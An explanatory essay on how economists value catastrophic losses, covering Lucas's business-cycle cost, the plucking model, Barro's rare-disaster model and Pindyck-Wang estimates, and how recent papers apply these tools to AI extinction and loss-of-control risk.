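# Modelling the welfare cost of catastrophic AI risk in economic analysis

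## What do economists mean by the welfare cost of a catastrophe?

The welfare cost of a bad event is the share of consumption that people would give up every year to be rid of it. If the cost is 5 percent, people would be as well off with the event as they would be without it and consuming 5 percent less every year. This lets economists compare very different harms. In *Macroeconomic Priorities*, his 2003 presidential address to the American Economic Association, Lucas used the measure to rank ordinary economic policies, and estimated that ending 10 percent inflation would be worth about 1 percent of income in perpetuity. Other economists applied the method to depressions, wars, pandemics and climate change. In the last few years, some have applied it to catastrophes that advanced AI might cause, with estimates ranging from a fraction of a percent to nearly all consumption.

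### Utility, risk and time

Utility is a number for how well off a person is at a given level of consumption. It rises with consumption but ever more slowly, since an extra $1,000 a year matters more to someone who lives on $10,000 than to someone who lives on $100,000. Most work on catastrophes uses one family of curves, the constant-relative-risk-aversion function:

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or log c when γ = 1

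Here c is consumption and γ (gamma) is relative risk aversion, which sets how fast the curve flattens. The value of one more unit of consumption is c^(−γ). Doubling a person's consumption therefore cuts the value of the next dollar to a half when γ is 1, a quarter when γ is 2, and a sixteenth when γ is 4. Lucas gave 1 to 4 as the range in use. Models of AI use a similarly wide range. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) tests values from 0.7 to 2, while *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) uses 4 as its baseline.

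Economists value a gamble by its expected utility, which they calculate by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a fair coin toss either leaves a person's consumption at 100 or cuts it to 50. With γ = 2, the utility function becomes −1/c, so the two outcomes have utilities of −0.01 and −0.02, and the expected utility is −0.015. The gamble's certainty equivalent is the safe level of consumption that gives the same utility, in this case 66.7. It is below the average outcome of 75 because a fall from 75 to 50 lowers utility more than a rise from 75 to 100 increases it.

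Economists discount future utility, giving utility t years from now a weight of e^(−ρt), where ρ is the discount rate. Growiec and Prettner use rates from 0.2 to 5 percent a year. A year of life a century from now counts 82 percent as much as a year today at the lowest rate, but less than 1 percent as much at the highest. The discount rate partly reflects impatience, but it can also reflect the chance that nobody will be alive in the future. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that the rate should include the risk of human extinction for this reason, whereas people can at least partly hedge the risk of their own death by having children. The awkward result is that a higher risk of extinction reduces the weight on the future, which weakens the incentive to invest in preventing extinction.

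In this function, γ also determines how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over the years. Growiec and Prettner admit in *The Economics of p(doom)* that nobody knows whether a preference for smooth consumption is closely related to a willingness to risk humanity's survival. They use the function anyway, as do most papers in this literature, because it is tractable.

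### The cost as a share of consumption

Without the coin, the person would have 100 for certain. With it, she is as well off as if she had 66.7 for certain. She would therefore give up to a third of her consumption to be rid of the coin, and that third is the coin's welfare cost. It is larger than her average loss, which is a quarter.

The same arithmetic applies if two dates replace the two outcomes of the coin toss. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) defines willingness to pay as the largest share of consumption that society would sacrifice "now and forever" to prevent a catastrophe. In its example, with γ = 2 and no discounting, consumption is 1 today and a catastrophe will certainly halve it at a later date. Society would give up 33 percent of consumption at both dates to prevent this.

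If a second catastrophe would halve consumption again, society's willingness to pay to prevent the first one alone rises to 40 percent of consumption, because each unit of consumption saved is worth more in a poorer future. Society would pay 60 percent to prevent both, rather than 80, because each further sacrifice is harder to bear once it has given up 40 percent. The amounts it would pay to prevent large risks can't simply be added together, and no society can give up more than all it consumes. Cost-benefit rules that work for a dam or a road can therefore fail. If preventing each catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption, each project passes the test on its own, because the benefit, measured by willingness to pay, is 40 percent. Yet Martin and Pindyck show that society does best to prevent just one.

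Papers often state the welfare cost as a percentage of different things. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). The ceiling of 100 percent does not apply here because Jones compares a single year's income with the value of all the years a person has left, perhaps forty. He suggests spreading the payment over a decade or two, at 5 to 10 percent of income a year. Growiec and Prettner's figures are instead for payments made every year forever. In one of their cases, a well-behaved AI would raise growth to 30 percent a year, but there is a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity at once. With γ = 1 and a discount rate of 3 percent, people would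 give up 87.5 percent of consumption each year to remove that chance.

### Paying to avoid a risk and being paid to accept it

Economists call the amount people would pay to remove a risk their willingness to pay, and the amount someone would have to pay them to take it on their willingness to accept. In the coin example, willingness to accept is the percentage increase in both payoffs that would make the gamble as good as a safe 100. With γ = 2 it is 50 percent, since 66.7 times 1.5 is 100.

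| γ | Certainty equivalent | Would pay to remove the coin | Would have to be paid to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7 | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| 2 | 66.7 | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 60.6 | 39.4% | 65.1% |

For a small gamble, the difference almost disappears. If tails cut consumption to 99 instead of 50, the person with γ = 2 would pay 0.503 percent and would accept 0.505 percent. In general, a payment of w corresponds to a top-up of w/(1−w), so 1 percent becomes 1.01 percent but 90 percent becomes 900 percent. People can pay no more than everything they have, but the top-up they ask for has no upper limit.

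Published figures are not always directly comparable, because Lucas's formula measures how much extra consumption would compensate people for living with the risk, while others measure how much people would give up to remove it. Barro (2006) found in *On the Welfare Costs of Consumption Uncertainty* that society would accept output about 21 percent lower each year to be free of wars and depressions. By Lucas's measure, the same cost is about 26 percent.

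The two amounts differ much more when the risk is of death, because money is no use to someone who dies. *Life and Time*, a teaching text, gives the example of someone with $1 million who faces a 50 percent chance of dying and would pay $700,000 to avoid it. If her utility follows a simple power curve fitted to that answer, she would need about $2.3 million on top of her million to accept the same risk. Under the assumptions in Growiec and Prettner's more extreme example, people who would pay 87.5 percent of their consumption to remove the 10 percent chance of extinction would need about ten times their consumption to accept it. With γ at 1.5, no sum would be enough, because utility then has a ceiling and they are already close to it.

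People in experiments ask for more compensation than the curve alone would predict, even when little is at stake. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* describes the standard set-up, in which one person names a price for giving up a coffee mug and another names a price for buying one. The seller's price is usually much higher. Shogren, Shin and colleagues tested one proposed cause, a lack of substitutes, in *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness To Accept*. They found that the two prices converged for mugs and candy bars but stayed apart for a reduction in health risk, even after repeated rounds of trading with full information. If that carries over to catastrophes, where nothing can substitute for what is lost, whether people are asked what they would pay or what they would accept could matter more than the value chosen for γ.

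It makes sense to ask what people would pay to reduce a danger that already exists. If a company proposes to create the danger, the natural question is how much compensation they would need to accept it, and that amount is larger. Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer, and Growiec and Prettner's payment figures rest on the same assumption. Neither set of figures therefore measures the compensation that the public could ask for.

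### Why a fall in GDP is not a welfare cost

GDP measures what an economy produces in a year, but not leisure, safety, how long people live or who gets the output. Lucas gives the example of France, where output per adult and hours of work were both about 70 percent of the American level. He cites a calculation that moving to American tax rates would be worth about 20 percent of consumption to French households in the long run. That is well below the 43 percent rise in output needed to match America's, because the extra work uses up free time that people value.

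The two measures differ even more in epidemics. Martin and Pindyck (2019) point out in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* that the influenza of 1918–19 killed 4 to 5 percent of the population of Europe and the United States but barely changed GDP. American GDP did fall by nearly 4 percent during Covid-19, but Jones interprets much of that fall as something people "spent", by staying at home, to avoid dying. The deaths were an additional loss. Using an early estimate that the virus would kill 0.44 percent of people, a model he built with two colleagues in 2020 put society's willingness to pay to avoid the pandemic at 28 percent of GDP.

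Some changes in income are not losses to society. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) measures welfare by the expected logarithm of consumption. It treats higher wages as a transfer from owners to workers, and the only welfare cost it counts from them is the extra diversion by AI that they cause.

### Five kinds of loss

This literature covers five kinds of AI outcome: a temporary drop in output, a permanent drop in output, a shift of income away from most households, mass death, and extinction.

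The welfare cost of a temporary fall in consumption, unlike that of a permanent one, depends on how long it lasts as well as how deep it is. With γ = 1 and a discount rate of 3 percent, people would permanently give up 1.9 percent of consumption to prevent a 20 percent fall that starts today and lasts three years, and 12 percent to prevent one that lasts thirty. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts the cost of a scenario in which a shutdown leads to "decades of economic dislocation" at $16.7 trillion, based on the drop in world GDP in the first three years of the Great Depression. This estimate, which is presented as conservative, adds up lost output and does not measure utility.

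A permanent fall lowers every later year too, so its welfare cost depends on the discount rate and on whether economies ever return to their earlier trend. If the same 20 percent fall never ends, its welfare cost is the full 20 percent. Barro thinks the permanent case is the realistic one because, although the United States returned to its earlier trend after the Depression and the Second World War, most of the other rich countries he examined did not. Growiec and Prettner model an AI version, in which a world that depends on AI for everything loses it and has to rebuild with human labor.

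A shift of income is different because total output may hold steady or rise while most people lose, so its welfare cost depends on how one adds up gains and losses across people. If two equal groups each consume 100 and AI moves 50 from one to the other, total consumption is unchanged, but average utility with γ = 2 falls as much as it would if everyone's consumption were cut by 25 percent. In *Hedging the Singularity*, income moves from households to the owners of AI, and because incomplete markets give households no way to share in the gain, they may veto a technology that would benefit society as a whole.

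To measure the welfare cost of mass death, economists need a value for being alive, which the utility curve does not include. With γ = 2, utility is −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption. Setting the utility of the dead at zero would therefore make death an improvement, while treating death as zero consumption would make it infinitely bad. Jones adds a constant to the function so that an ordinary life has utility well above zero. Choices between gambles over consumption can't reveal how large this constant should be, so economists infer it from what people accept in exchange for small risks of death, which they express as the value of a statistical life.

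Extinction leaves no survivors to carry on, pay or be compensated. It also removes everyone who would have lived later, and how much to count them is a moral choice. The welfare cost of extinction also depends on the value of being alive. Growiec and Prettner set that value by assuming a subsistence level of consumption at which life is worth no more than death. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, so for someone who spends $47,000 a year, it would be a dollar a year. If the level were 1 percent of today's consumption instead, their figure of 87.5 percent would fall to about 77 percent.

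## Does a catastrophe count as a swing around the trend or as a loss of average output?

Lucas applied the consumption measure to the ordinary booms and recessions of the American economy after the Second World War, and found that people should give up almost no consumption to eliminate them. His result assumes that recessions are swings around a trend that would be the same without them. If booms don't make up for the output lost in recessions, then recessions lower average consumption, and their welfare cost can be many times larger.

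### The cost of swings around a fixed trend

Lucas starts with a single consumer who stands for the whole country. Her consumption in year t is

c_t = A e^(μt) × e^(−σ²/2) × ε_t

Here A e^(μt) is a trend growing at rate μ, and ε_t is a random shock whose logarithm is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ². The shock averages slightly more than 1, because a rise in its logarithm adds more to consumption than an equal fall subtracts. The factor e^(−σ²/2) cancels this excess, so average consumption equals the trend.

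Lucas then looks for λ, the fraction by which her consumption would have to rise, in good years and bad, to make her as well off as she would be on the trend itself. With the constant-relative-risk-aversion function, the growth rate and the discount rate cancel out, and the same condition holds for every year:

(1 + λ)^(1−γ) × e^(−γ(1−γ)σ²/2) = 1

Taking logarithms gives log(1 + λ) = γσ²/2. When λ is small, this is very nearly

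λ ≈ ½ γσ²

The cost is therefore half of γ times the variance of log consumption. In US data for 1947 to 2001, the standard deviation of log consumption per person around its trend was 0.032, so consumption was typically about 3 percent above or below trend. With γ = 1, the cost is 0.05 percent of consumption, or $25 a year for someone who spends $50,000. With γ = 4, the top of Lucas's range, it is still only about $100.

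*The cost of business cycles and the benefits of stabilization* (Barlevy 2005) puts Lucas's first estimate, from 1987, even lower, at 0.008 percent. Lucas used a more flexible trend then, which follows the data more closely and leaves typical deviations of only 1.3 percent. The choice of trend thus changes the estimate by a factor of six, though both estimates are tiny.

These estimates are tiny because they assume that removing the swings leaves the average unchanged. Lucas compares a risky path with a smooth path that has the same mean, so his figure measures only the cost of risk and includes no loss of average output. Barlevy illustrates this with unemployment. Suppose workers face a 3 percent chance of unemployment in booms and 9 percent in recessions, and the two are equally common. A government that hires people in recessions but not in booms could hold the chance steady at 6 percent.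 Workers' lives would be more predictable, but they would spend just as much time out of work over the years.

### Downturns as drops below a ceiling

In 1964, Milton Friedman instead compared output to a string stretched along the underside of a board. The board represents the most the economy can produce, and recessions occasionally pluck the string downward. Without recessions, output would stay at that maximum, so its average would be higher.

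Dupraz, Nakamura and Steinsson's *A Plucking Model of Business Cycles* (2019 working paper, published in a journal in 2025) tested Friedman's idea on monthly US unemployment from 1948 to early 2020. If Friedman was right, a deep recession should lead to a large recovery, because the economy has further to climb back to the ceiling, but the size of a recovery should not predict the size of the next recession. If the economy instead swung evenly around its average, the two relationships would be equally strong.

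The data fit Friedman's picture. For each extra percentage point that unemployment rose in a recession, it fell by an extra 1.12 points in the recovery that followed, and the size of the recession accounted for 59 percent of the variation in the size of the recovery. Larger recoveries were followed by slightly smaller recessions, but that link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Unemployment also rose about twice as fast as it fell, by 1.9 points a year against 0.9. The sample has only ten complete recessions, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the difference between the two directions is large.

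Dupraz and colleagues attribute the pattern to employers raising wages readily but rarely cutting them. When demand for labor rises, wages go up and unemployment falls only a little. When demand falls, wages stay where they are and firms hire fewer people or lay workers off. The unemployed can't simply undercut a firm's staff by offering to work for less, because finding an employer takes time and money. Once a worker and a firm have found each other, the worker has some bargaining power and no reason to bid the wage down. Many people who lose a secure job go through several short-lived ones before they find another secure one, which makes recoveries slow.

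When Dupraz and colleagues remove all economy-wide shocks from their model, average unemployment falls from 5.7 to 3.8 percent. In earlier versions, such as the draft by Dupraz, Nakamura and Steinsson (2018), it fell from 5.8 to 4.6 percent, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on how the labor market is modeled. Average unemployment also rises more than proportionally with the size of the shocks. Shocks of the usual size add 1.9 percentage points, and making them 50 percent larger adds another 2.7, which brings average unemployment to 8.4 percent.

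The welfare gain from removing the shocks is smaller than the rise in employment, because people who work more have less free time and firms spend more on hiring when workers are scarce. Dupraz and colleagues estimate the gain at 0.65 percent of consumption if people value time out of work as leisure, and at 1.20 percent if they enjoy it no more than time at work. These are 13 and 24 times Lucas's estimate.

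A simpler calculation gives a similar result. In 1988 DeLong and Summers argued that good policy would "fill in troughs without shaving off the peaks." Barlevy applied this to consumption by drawing a line through the peaks of successive booms and measuring how far consumption fell below it. The average shortfall was 1.6 percent, or 1.9 percent when he estimated the line using DeLong and Summers's method. The welfare cost is about as large as the shortfall, because risk alone adds so little for swings of this size.

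### The natural-rate reply

Many economists hold instead that unemployment and output move around a "natural rate," which depends on things like technology, taxes and how easily workers and firms find each other. On this view, changes in money and spending can push the economy above or below that rate for a few years but can't alter the rate itself. In a statistical study, Shapiro and Watson attributed less than 30 percent of short-run variation in US output to changes in money and spending. Lucas concluded from this that policy could not, or should not, remove more than that share. Most of the rest may be an efficient response to changes in technology, in which case smoothing it would make people worse off.

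This doesn't settle whether recessions lower average output. As Lucas acknowledged, Shapiro and Watson assumed, without testing it, that changes in money and spending have no long-run effect on output. That assumption is compatible with Friedman's plucking model, in which the effect of each pluck also fades with time. Average output is lower in that model because new plucks keep coming and good shocks do too little to offset them.

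A better reply is that the effect on the average could be small. Economists have found such an effect without assuming that wages resist cuts. According to *The (un)importance of unemployment fluctuations for welfare*, business cycles raise average unemployment because employment responds nonlinearly to the rate at which people find jobs. Suppose that 2 percent of workers lose their jobs each month and 40 percent of the unemployed find one. Unemployment then settles at 4.8 percent. If the job-finding rate is instead 30 percent in bad times and 50 percent in good times, unemployment settles at 6.3 and 3.8 percent, and the average is slightly higher, at 5.0 percent. Dupraz and colleagues report that in models of this type, where wages are equally slow to rise and to fall, fluctuations raise average unemployment by only 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points. Most of their own result therefore comes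 from the resistance to wage cuts.

Swings in employment can also lower average welfare without lowering average employment. Gali, Gertler and Lopez Salido (2007) showed in *Markups Gaps and the Welfare Costs of Business Cycles* that a fall in employment below its natural level reduces welfare by more than an equal rise above it increases welfare. Barlevy reports that they estimated the benefit of steady employment at 0.30 to 0.75 percent of consumption.

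Risk can even raise average consumption. In a model by Krusell and Smith that Lucas discusses, families can't insure against losing their jobs, so they save more when the economy is unstable. The extra savings build up the capital stock, and average consumption ends up higher in the riskier economy, although people consume less while they build up those savings.

For ordinary recessions, the evidence on unemployment favors Friedman's view, but how much they reduce average output remains uncertain. Catastrophes leave much less room for dispute, because no unusually good year makes up for a war or an epidemic that destroys a third of output, in the way a boom may make up for a recession. Preventing such an event raises average consumption on either view. The remaining question is how much of its welfare cost comes from the lower average and how much from the risk.

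### Mean loss and pure risk cost

Suppose that every year there is a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe that destroys 30 percent of that year's consumption, after which consumption returns to normal. With γ = 4, utility is −1/(3c³), so what matters is the average value of 1/c³. If normal consumption is 1, this is

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 1/0.7³ = 1.0383

This corresponds to a certainty equivalent of 0.9875, so people would give up about 1.25 percent of their consumption every year to eliminate the risk. The catastrophe lowers average consumption by 0.6 percent (2 percent of 30 percent), which is the mean loss. The remaining 0.65 percent is the pure risk cost, the amount people would pay to replace the gamble with a steady income equal to its average.

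If the catastrophe destroys 90 percent of consumption instead, the mean loss is only 1.8 percent, but the term 1/0.7³, which is about 3, becomes 1/0.1³, which is 1,000. The average rises to 20.98, the certainty equivalent falls to 0.36, and people would give up about 64 percent of their consumption every year.

| | 30% loss | 90% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare cost | 1.25% | 64% |
| Mean loss | 0.6% | 1.8% |
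| Pure risk cost | 0.65% | 62% |
| ½γ × variance of log consumption | 0.50% | 21% |
| ½γ × variance of consumption | 0.35% | 3.2% |

The last two rows give estimates of the pure risk cost from the variance formula. Lucas's version uses the variance of log consumption, while Barlevy's uses the variance of percentage deviations from trend. The choice makes no practical difference for recessions, when consumption moves by a few percent. For a 30 percent loss, both versions give figures that are too low but of the right order of magnitude. For a 90 percent loss, Lucas's version gives a third of the true figure and Barlevy's gives a twentieth.

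Lucas's formula fails here because variance grows much more slowly than the harm as the loss gets deeper. When the loss rises from 30 to 90 percent, the variance of consumption grows 9-fold and the variance of log consumption 42-fold, but the fall in utility in the bad year grows about 520-fold. The formula is exact when log consumption follows a bell curve, which has good years to match the bad ones and almost no chance of an extreme loss. Catastrophic risk is very far from a bell curve because the losses are rare and deep, with no matching gains.

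The large figure also depends heavily on γ. With γ = 2, people would give up 15 percent of consumption to eliminate the risk of the 90 percent loss. With γ = 1, they would give up only 4.5 percent, and the mean loss accounts for two-fifths of that. For the 30 percent loss, the amount they would give up ranges only from 0.7 percent with γ = 1 to 1.25 percent with γ = 4. Economists who disagree about risk aversion can therefore agree fairly closely about a severe depression but disagree widely about a near-total collapse.

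### Losses that last, and slower growth

In these examples consumption recovers after a single year. If each catastrophe instead cut consumption permanently by 30 percent, with the same 2 percent chance every year, people would suffer on average one catastrophe in the first fifty years and two in the first century. If consumption otherwise grew at 2 percent a year and the discount rate were 3 percent, the welfare cost with γ = 4 would rise from 1.25 percent to about 17 percent. About 7 points of this would be mean loss, because average consumption would grow by only 1.4 percent a year, and the other 10 would be pure risk cost. If each catastrophe permanently destroyed 90 percent of consumption, expected utility would be infinitely negative, and people would give up any share of their consumption short of all of it to eliminate the risk.

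Research on business cycles, which involve smaller losses, also finds that lasting shocks do more harm than brief ones. Barlevy cites estimates by Obstfeld that American fluctuations cost at most 0.5 percent of consumption if each shock lasts a year, and up to 1.8 percent if shocks are permanent. Alvarez and Jermann, whose work Barlevy and Lucas both discuss, inferred the cost of risk from the prices of stocks and other assets instead of choosing a utility function. They found that removing swings of eight years or less would be worth about 0.3 percent of consumption, and removing all variation around the trend about 30 percent. Investors seem to mind long slumps far more than short ones. Barro's estimate of 21 percent for wars and depressions also reflects his view that most of their damage is permanent.

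Barlevy warns that monetary and fiscal policy could not achieve most of these gains, because permanent shocks are mostly changes in what the economy can produce. This is a good reason not to assume that central banks could deliver the larger gains, but it applies less to a catastrophe that people could prevent by other means, such as a vaccine or a safer technology.

A temporary fall in national output can also do lasting harm to some people. Workers who lose their jobs in a recession often return at lower pay, and their earnings may stay low for years after the economy has recovered. Krebs, in work that Barlevy reviews, assumed that these losses are permanent and estimated that people would give up 7.5 percent of consumption to eliminate business cycles. Other researchers used the same utility function but assumed that the losses slowly fade, and their estimate was 0.6 percent. The two assumptions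 are hard to distinguish in the data because a loss that lasts for most of a career looks much like a permanent one.

A fall in the growth rate does little damage at first, but the losses accumulate. With γ = 1 and a discount rate of 3 percent, people would give up 8 percent of consumption every year to prevent growth from slowing permanently by a quarter of a percentage point, and 28 percent to prevent a slowdown of a full point. In *The Cost of Business Cycles Under Endogenous Growth*, Barlevy argues that business cycles lower the growth rate of consumption because investment has diminishing returns within any one year. An economy that invests in bursts therefore grows more slowly than one that invests the same total steadily. He puts the cost at 7.5 to 8 percent of consumption. Lucas considered this line of research promising but pointed out that the result depends on how quickly those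 returns diminish, about which there is little evidence.

### How models of AI treat catastrophe

Some economic models of AI contain no catastrophe. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, model the American economy up to 2030 as AI takes over a growing share of office and professional work. GDP in 2030 is higher than it would have been without AI in all three scenarios, by 1.6 percent in the mildest and 32 percent in the most extreme. They leave out catastrophic risks and business cycles, but say that either could matter in any of the scenarios. They also assign no probabilities to the scenarios, so one can't use them to calculate an expected loss or a variance.

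Their model includes slow wage adjustment, the same kind of friction that drives the plucking model. In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 would be 37 percent above its path without AI if pay in office and professional jobs adjusted at once, but only 29 percent above it if pay adjusted very slowly, because more people would be out of work. So AI can leave output below what was possible even while output is booming.

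Including a catastrophe term could reverse the conclusion about such a boom. Suppose AI raised everyone's consumption by 32 percent but also brought the 2 percent yearly chance of a 90 percent loss. Average consumption would still be 30 percent higher than without AI. People would be as well off as with a certain 26 percent rise in consumption if γ = 1, but as badly off as with a certain 52 percent fall if γ = 4.

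A model can include uncertainty and still leave out catastrophe, because the uncertainty may only be about how large the gains will be. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a model like this, in which households save heavily because they don't know whether further productivity booms will arrive. In the model's most dramatic scenarios, the chance of another boom is 50 percent a year for two years. The newsletter contrasts this model with work by Chow and colleagues (2026), who allow for the possibility that misaligned AI destroys the value of companies.

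In other models, AI lowers expected consumption. Growiec and Prettner model this in their case where the world loses the AI it depends on. *The Loss of Control Playbook* gives the mean loss from a shutdown, with no allowance for risk. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* counts what AI diverts from people, and because it sets γ to 1, risk adds relatively little to its results. In *Hedging the Singularity*, the households that lose income face something very like an economic disaster. Its baseline γ is 4, and at that value the pure risk cost of a deep loss is far larger than the mean loss.

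Jones, and Growiec and Prettner in their main cases, assume instead that AI may lower the chance of being alive to consume anything. Survivors' average consumption need not fall and may rise steeply, so neither the average nor the variance of their consumption would reflect the danger. Counting the dead as consuming nothing would capture only a small part of the harm. In Growiec and Prettner's example, a 10 percent chance of extinction lowers expected output by only 10 percent, and most of the 87.5 percent that people would pay to remove it comes from the value assigned to being alive in the model.

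## How are rare, very large losses of output valued?

Lucas's variance formula fails for rare, deep losses, so economists model them explicitly as drops in consumption, with their own probability and size. This approach comes from research on the stock market, and economists still use stock returns to check that the people in their models dislike risk about as much as real investors do.

### Why stocks pay so much more than bills

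*Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs* (Barro, 2007) reports that between 1880 and 2005, after inflation, stocks in eleven rich countries returned an average of 7.4 percent a year and short-term government bills 1.0 percent. Some gap makes sense because stocks are riskier, but Mehra and Prescott pointed out in 1985 that ordinary swings in consumption are far too small to explain one this large. People with the usual values of γ should have bought more stocks, pushing up their price until most of the gap disappeared.

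In 1988 Rietz proposed that investors also fear a crash much worse than any recession, but so unlikely that a few decades of data may not contain one. Mehra and Prescott were skeptical and, according to *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Ursua, 2011), asked for historical evidence of such crashes and some measure of how often they happen.

In a 2006 paper, Barro searched the GDP records of 35 countries over the twentieth century for falls in output per person of at least 15 percent, and found 60. Nearly all came from the two world wars, the Great Depression, or postwar depressions in Latin America and Asia. Sixty cases in 3,500 country-years give a probability of 1.7 percent a year. The falls ranged from 15 to 64 percent and averaged 29 percent. Barro and Ursua later added data on consumption and lowered the threshold to 10 percent. They found 125 falls in consumption across 28 countries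 and 183 in GDP across 40, averaging just over 20 percent. These falls took between three and four years on average from peak to trough.

In Barro's model, people consume everything the economy produces, and output Y changes from one year to the next as follows:

log Y(t+1) = log Y(t) + g + u + v

Here g is trend growth of 2.5 percent a year, and u is ordinary random variation with a standard deviation of 2 percent. The last term, v, is zero except in a disaster, which has a probability p of 1.7 percent a year. In a disaster, v equals log(1 − b), so output falls by a fraction b. Barro takes the values of b from the 60 historical cases. Neither kind of shock fades, so after a disaster the economy grows again from its lower level. Disasters therefore take about half a percentage point off average growth (a 1.7 percent chance of an average loss of 29 percent), which leaves 2.0 percent a year.

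The extra return that investors demand for holding stocks is then

γσ² + p × the average of b × [(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1]

where σ is the standard deviation of u. The first term is the reward for bearing ordinary swings. With γ = 4, it is only 0.16 percent a year. In the second term, b is the share of their money that stockholders lose in a disaster, and the square bracket measures how much more valuable an extra unit of consumption has become by then. After a 50 percent fall it is worth 16 times as much as before, so stocks lose their value exactly when people need the money most. Averaged over the historical disasters, the second term comes to 5.7 percent a year. The total of 5.9 percent is at the top of the observed range of 4 to 6 percent, which allows for the fact that companies' debts make their stocks riskier.

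Lucas's model can't explain the extra return investors demand for bearing risk. Barro insists that a model explain it, because one that can't is unlikely to measure correctly what people would pay to eliminate that risk.

### Separating risk aversion from patience over time

With the usual utility function, a γ of 4 also makes people strongly averse to uneven consumption over the years. Their elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ (psi), measures how readily they postpone consumption when saving pays better. In this function it always equals 1/γ, here a quarter. When the risk of disaster rises, such people save so much more that stock prices rise relative to dividends, but in reality bad news about the economy tends to push stock prices down.

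Barro therefore uses preferences developed by Epstein, Zin and Weil, which give each attitude its own number. In a standard form, a person's wellbeing U in year t is

U(t) = [(1 − β) × C(t)^(1−1/ψ) + β × Q(t)^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ))

C is consumption this year, β is the weight on the future, and Q is the certainty equivalent of wellbeing from next year on. A person first uses γ to reduce the uncertain future to a single safe value, Q, then uses ψ to weigh Q against consumption today. When ψ is above 1, greater disaster risk lowers stock prices, as Barro wants.

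Economists disagree about the size of ψ. Studies that compare national consumption growth with interest rates usually produce estimates well below 1. Barro argues that these estimates are biased toward zero because interest rates often move when risk changes. He prefers a value of 2, from a study by Gruber that compares people who pay different tax rates on their savings. The choice has a fairly small effect if the discount rate is adjusted to keep asset returns the same. With that adjustment and γ = 4, removing disasters is worth 24.0 percent of output if ψ is 2 and 17.3 percent if ψ is 0.25.

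### The price of removing disasters

Barro (2009), in *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs*, concludes that society would give up around 20 percent of GDP every year to eliminate disasters, and about 1.5 percent to eliminate ordinary fluctuations. The 1.5 percent figure is roughly eight times what Lucas's formula gives for the same risk aversion (γ), because Barro models ordinary shocks as permanent.

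Barro's 2007 draft illustrates the calculation with an asset that pays its owner a fixed share of the economy's output forever. The asset's price is 20.7 times its yearly payment in the baseline, which includes disasters, and would be about 23.7 times without them. With ψ = 2, people would be equally well off without disasters at (20.7/23.7)², or 76 percent, of current output, so they would give up as much as 24 percent of output to eliminate disasters.

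| γ | Extra return on stocks | Cost of disasters | Cost of ordinary fluctuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.9% | 24.0% | 1.65% |
| 3.5 | 3.9% | 16.1% | 1.30% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 11.8% | 1.12% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 4.6% | 0.74% |

Barro sets aside the lower rows because they don't match stock returns. Raising the probability of disaster to 4.1 percent a year would match them with γ still at 3, but people would then give up 60 percent of output to eliminate disasters. In this model, any combination that explains stock returns implies a large welfare cost.

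This reasoning depends on investors demanding high returns because they fear disasters. That is plausible but not certain. Bansal and Yaron explain the same returns by slow changes in the long-run growth rate, though their explanation needs a γ of about 10. If disasters account for only part of the gap between the returns on stocks and bills, γ could be 3 or lower and the cost of disasters closer to 10 percent than 20.

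Removing disasters would also raise average growth by the half percentage point a year that they now take away. Barro's 24 percent leaves out this gain because he holds average growth at 2.0 percent, so the whole figure reflects only risk. If growth also rises, people would give up 32.5 percent, of which 8.5 points come from the mean loss. The earlier estimate of 21 percent, which Barro calculated with the usual utility function, includes the growth gain. Without it, the figure is 16.7 percent, so about 4 of the 21 points come from the mean loss.

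The split between mean loss and risk depends on the order of the steps. If people first pay for the faster growth while disasters continue, the mean loss accounts for about 8 of the 21 points under Barro's formula. Extra growth is worth more to people who still face disasters, since they expect to be poorer. In either order, the risk accounts for most of the 21 percent.

### Reading the risk from financial markets

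In *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, Pindyck and Wang (2009) infer the risk of catastrophes from American economic and financial data for 1947 to 2008 rather than from historical disaster records. They do so because many recorded disasters belong to just three global events, and some of the threats that matter most today, such as nuclear terrorism, have no record at all.

Their model assumes that sudden shocks destroy part of the country's capital, which includes skills and know-how as well as machines and buildings. They infer how often these shocks occur and how large they are from the spread and skewness of monthly stock returns and the frequency of extreme returns. They then use the gap between stock returns and the safe interest rate to estimate γ at 3.1. The safe interest rate also ties ψ to the discount rate, and they set ψ at 1.5 in their baseline.

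They estimate that, on average, a shock arrives every 1.4 years and destroys about 4 percent of capital. Most shocks are therefore ordinary economic events. The probability of a shock that destroys at least 15 percent of capital is 1.7 percent a year, or 57 percent over fifty years.

Pindyck and Wang measure the welfare cost as the highest permanent tax on consumption that people would accept if the revenue paid for limiting all future shocks to some maximum size. Since the tax takes the same share of consumption every year, it measures the same thing as Barro's percentage of GDP.

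| Largest loss that could still happen | Highest acceptable tax |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 15% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |

The tax measures demand for protection, not whether a government could get that protection at that price, or at any price. Pindyck and Wang also distinguish it from insurance, which only moves a loss from one person to another. In their model, insurance against losses above 15 percent would cost 7.3 percent of consumption a year. Expected losses account for 3.8 percentage points of that, and the rest is what insurers would charge for bearing the risk.

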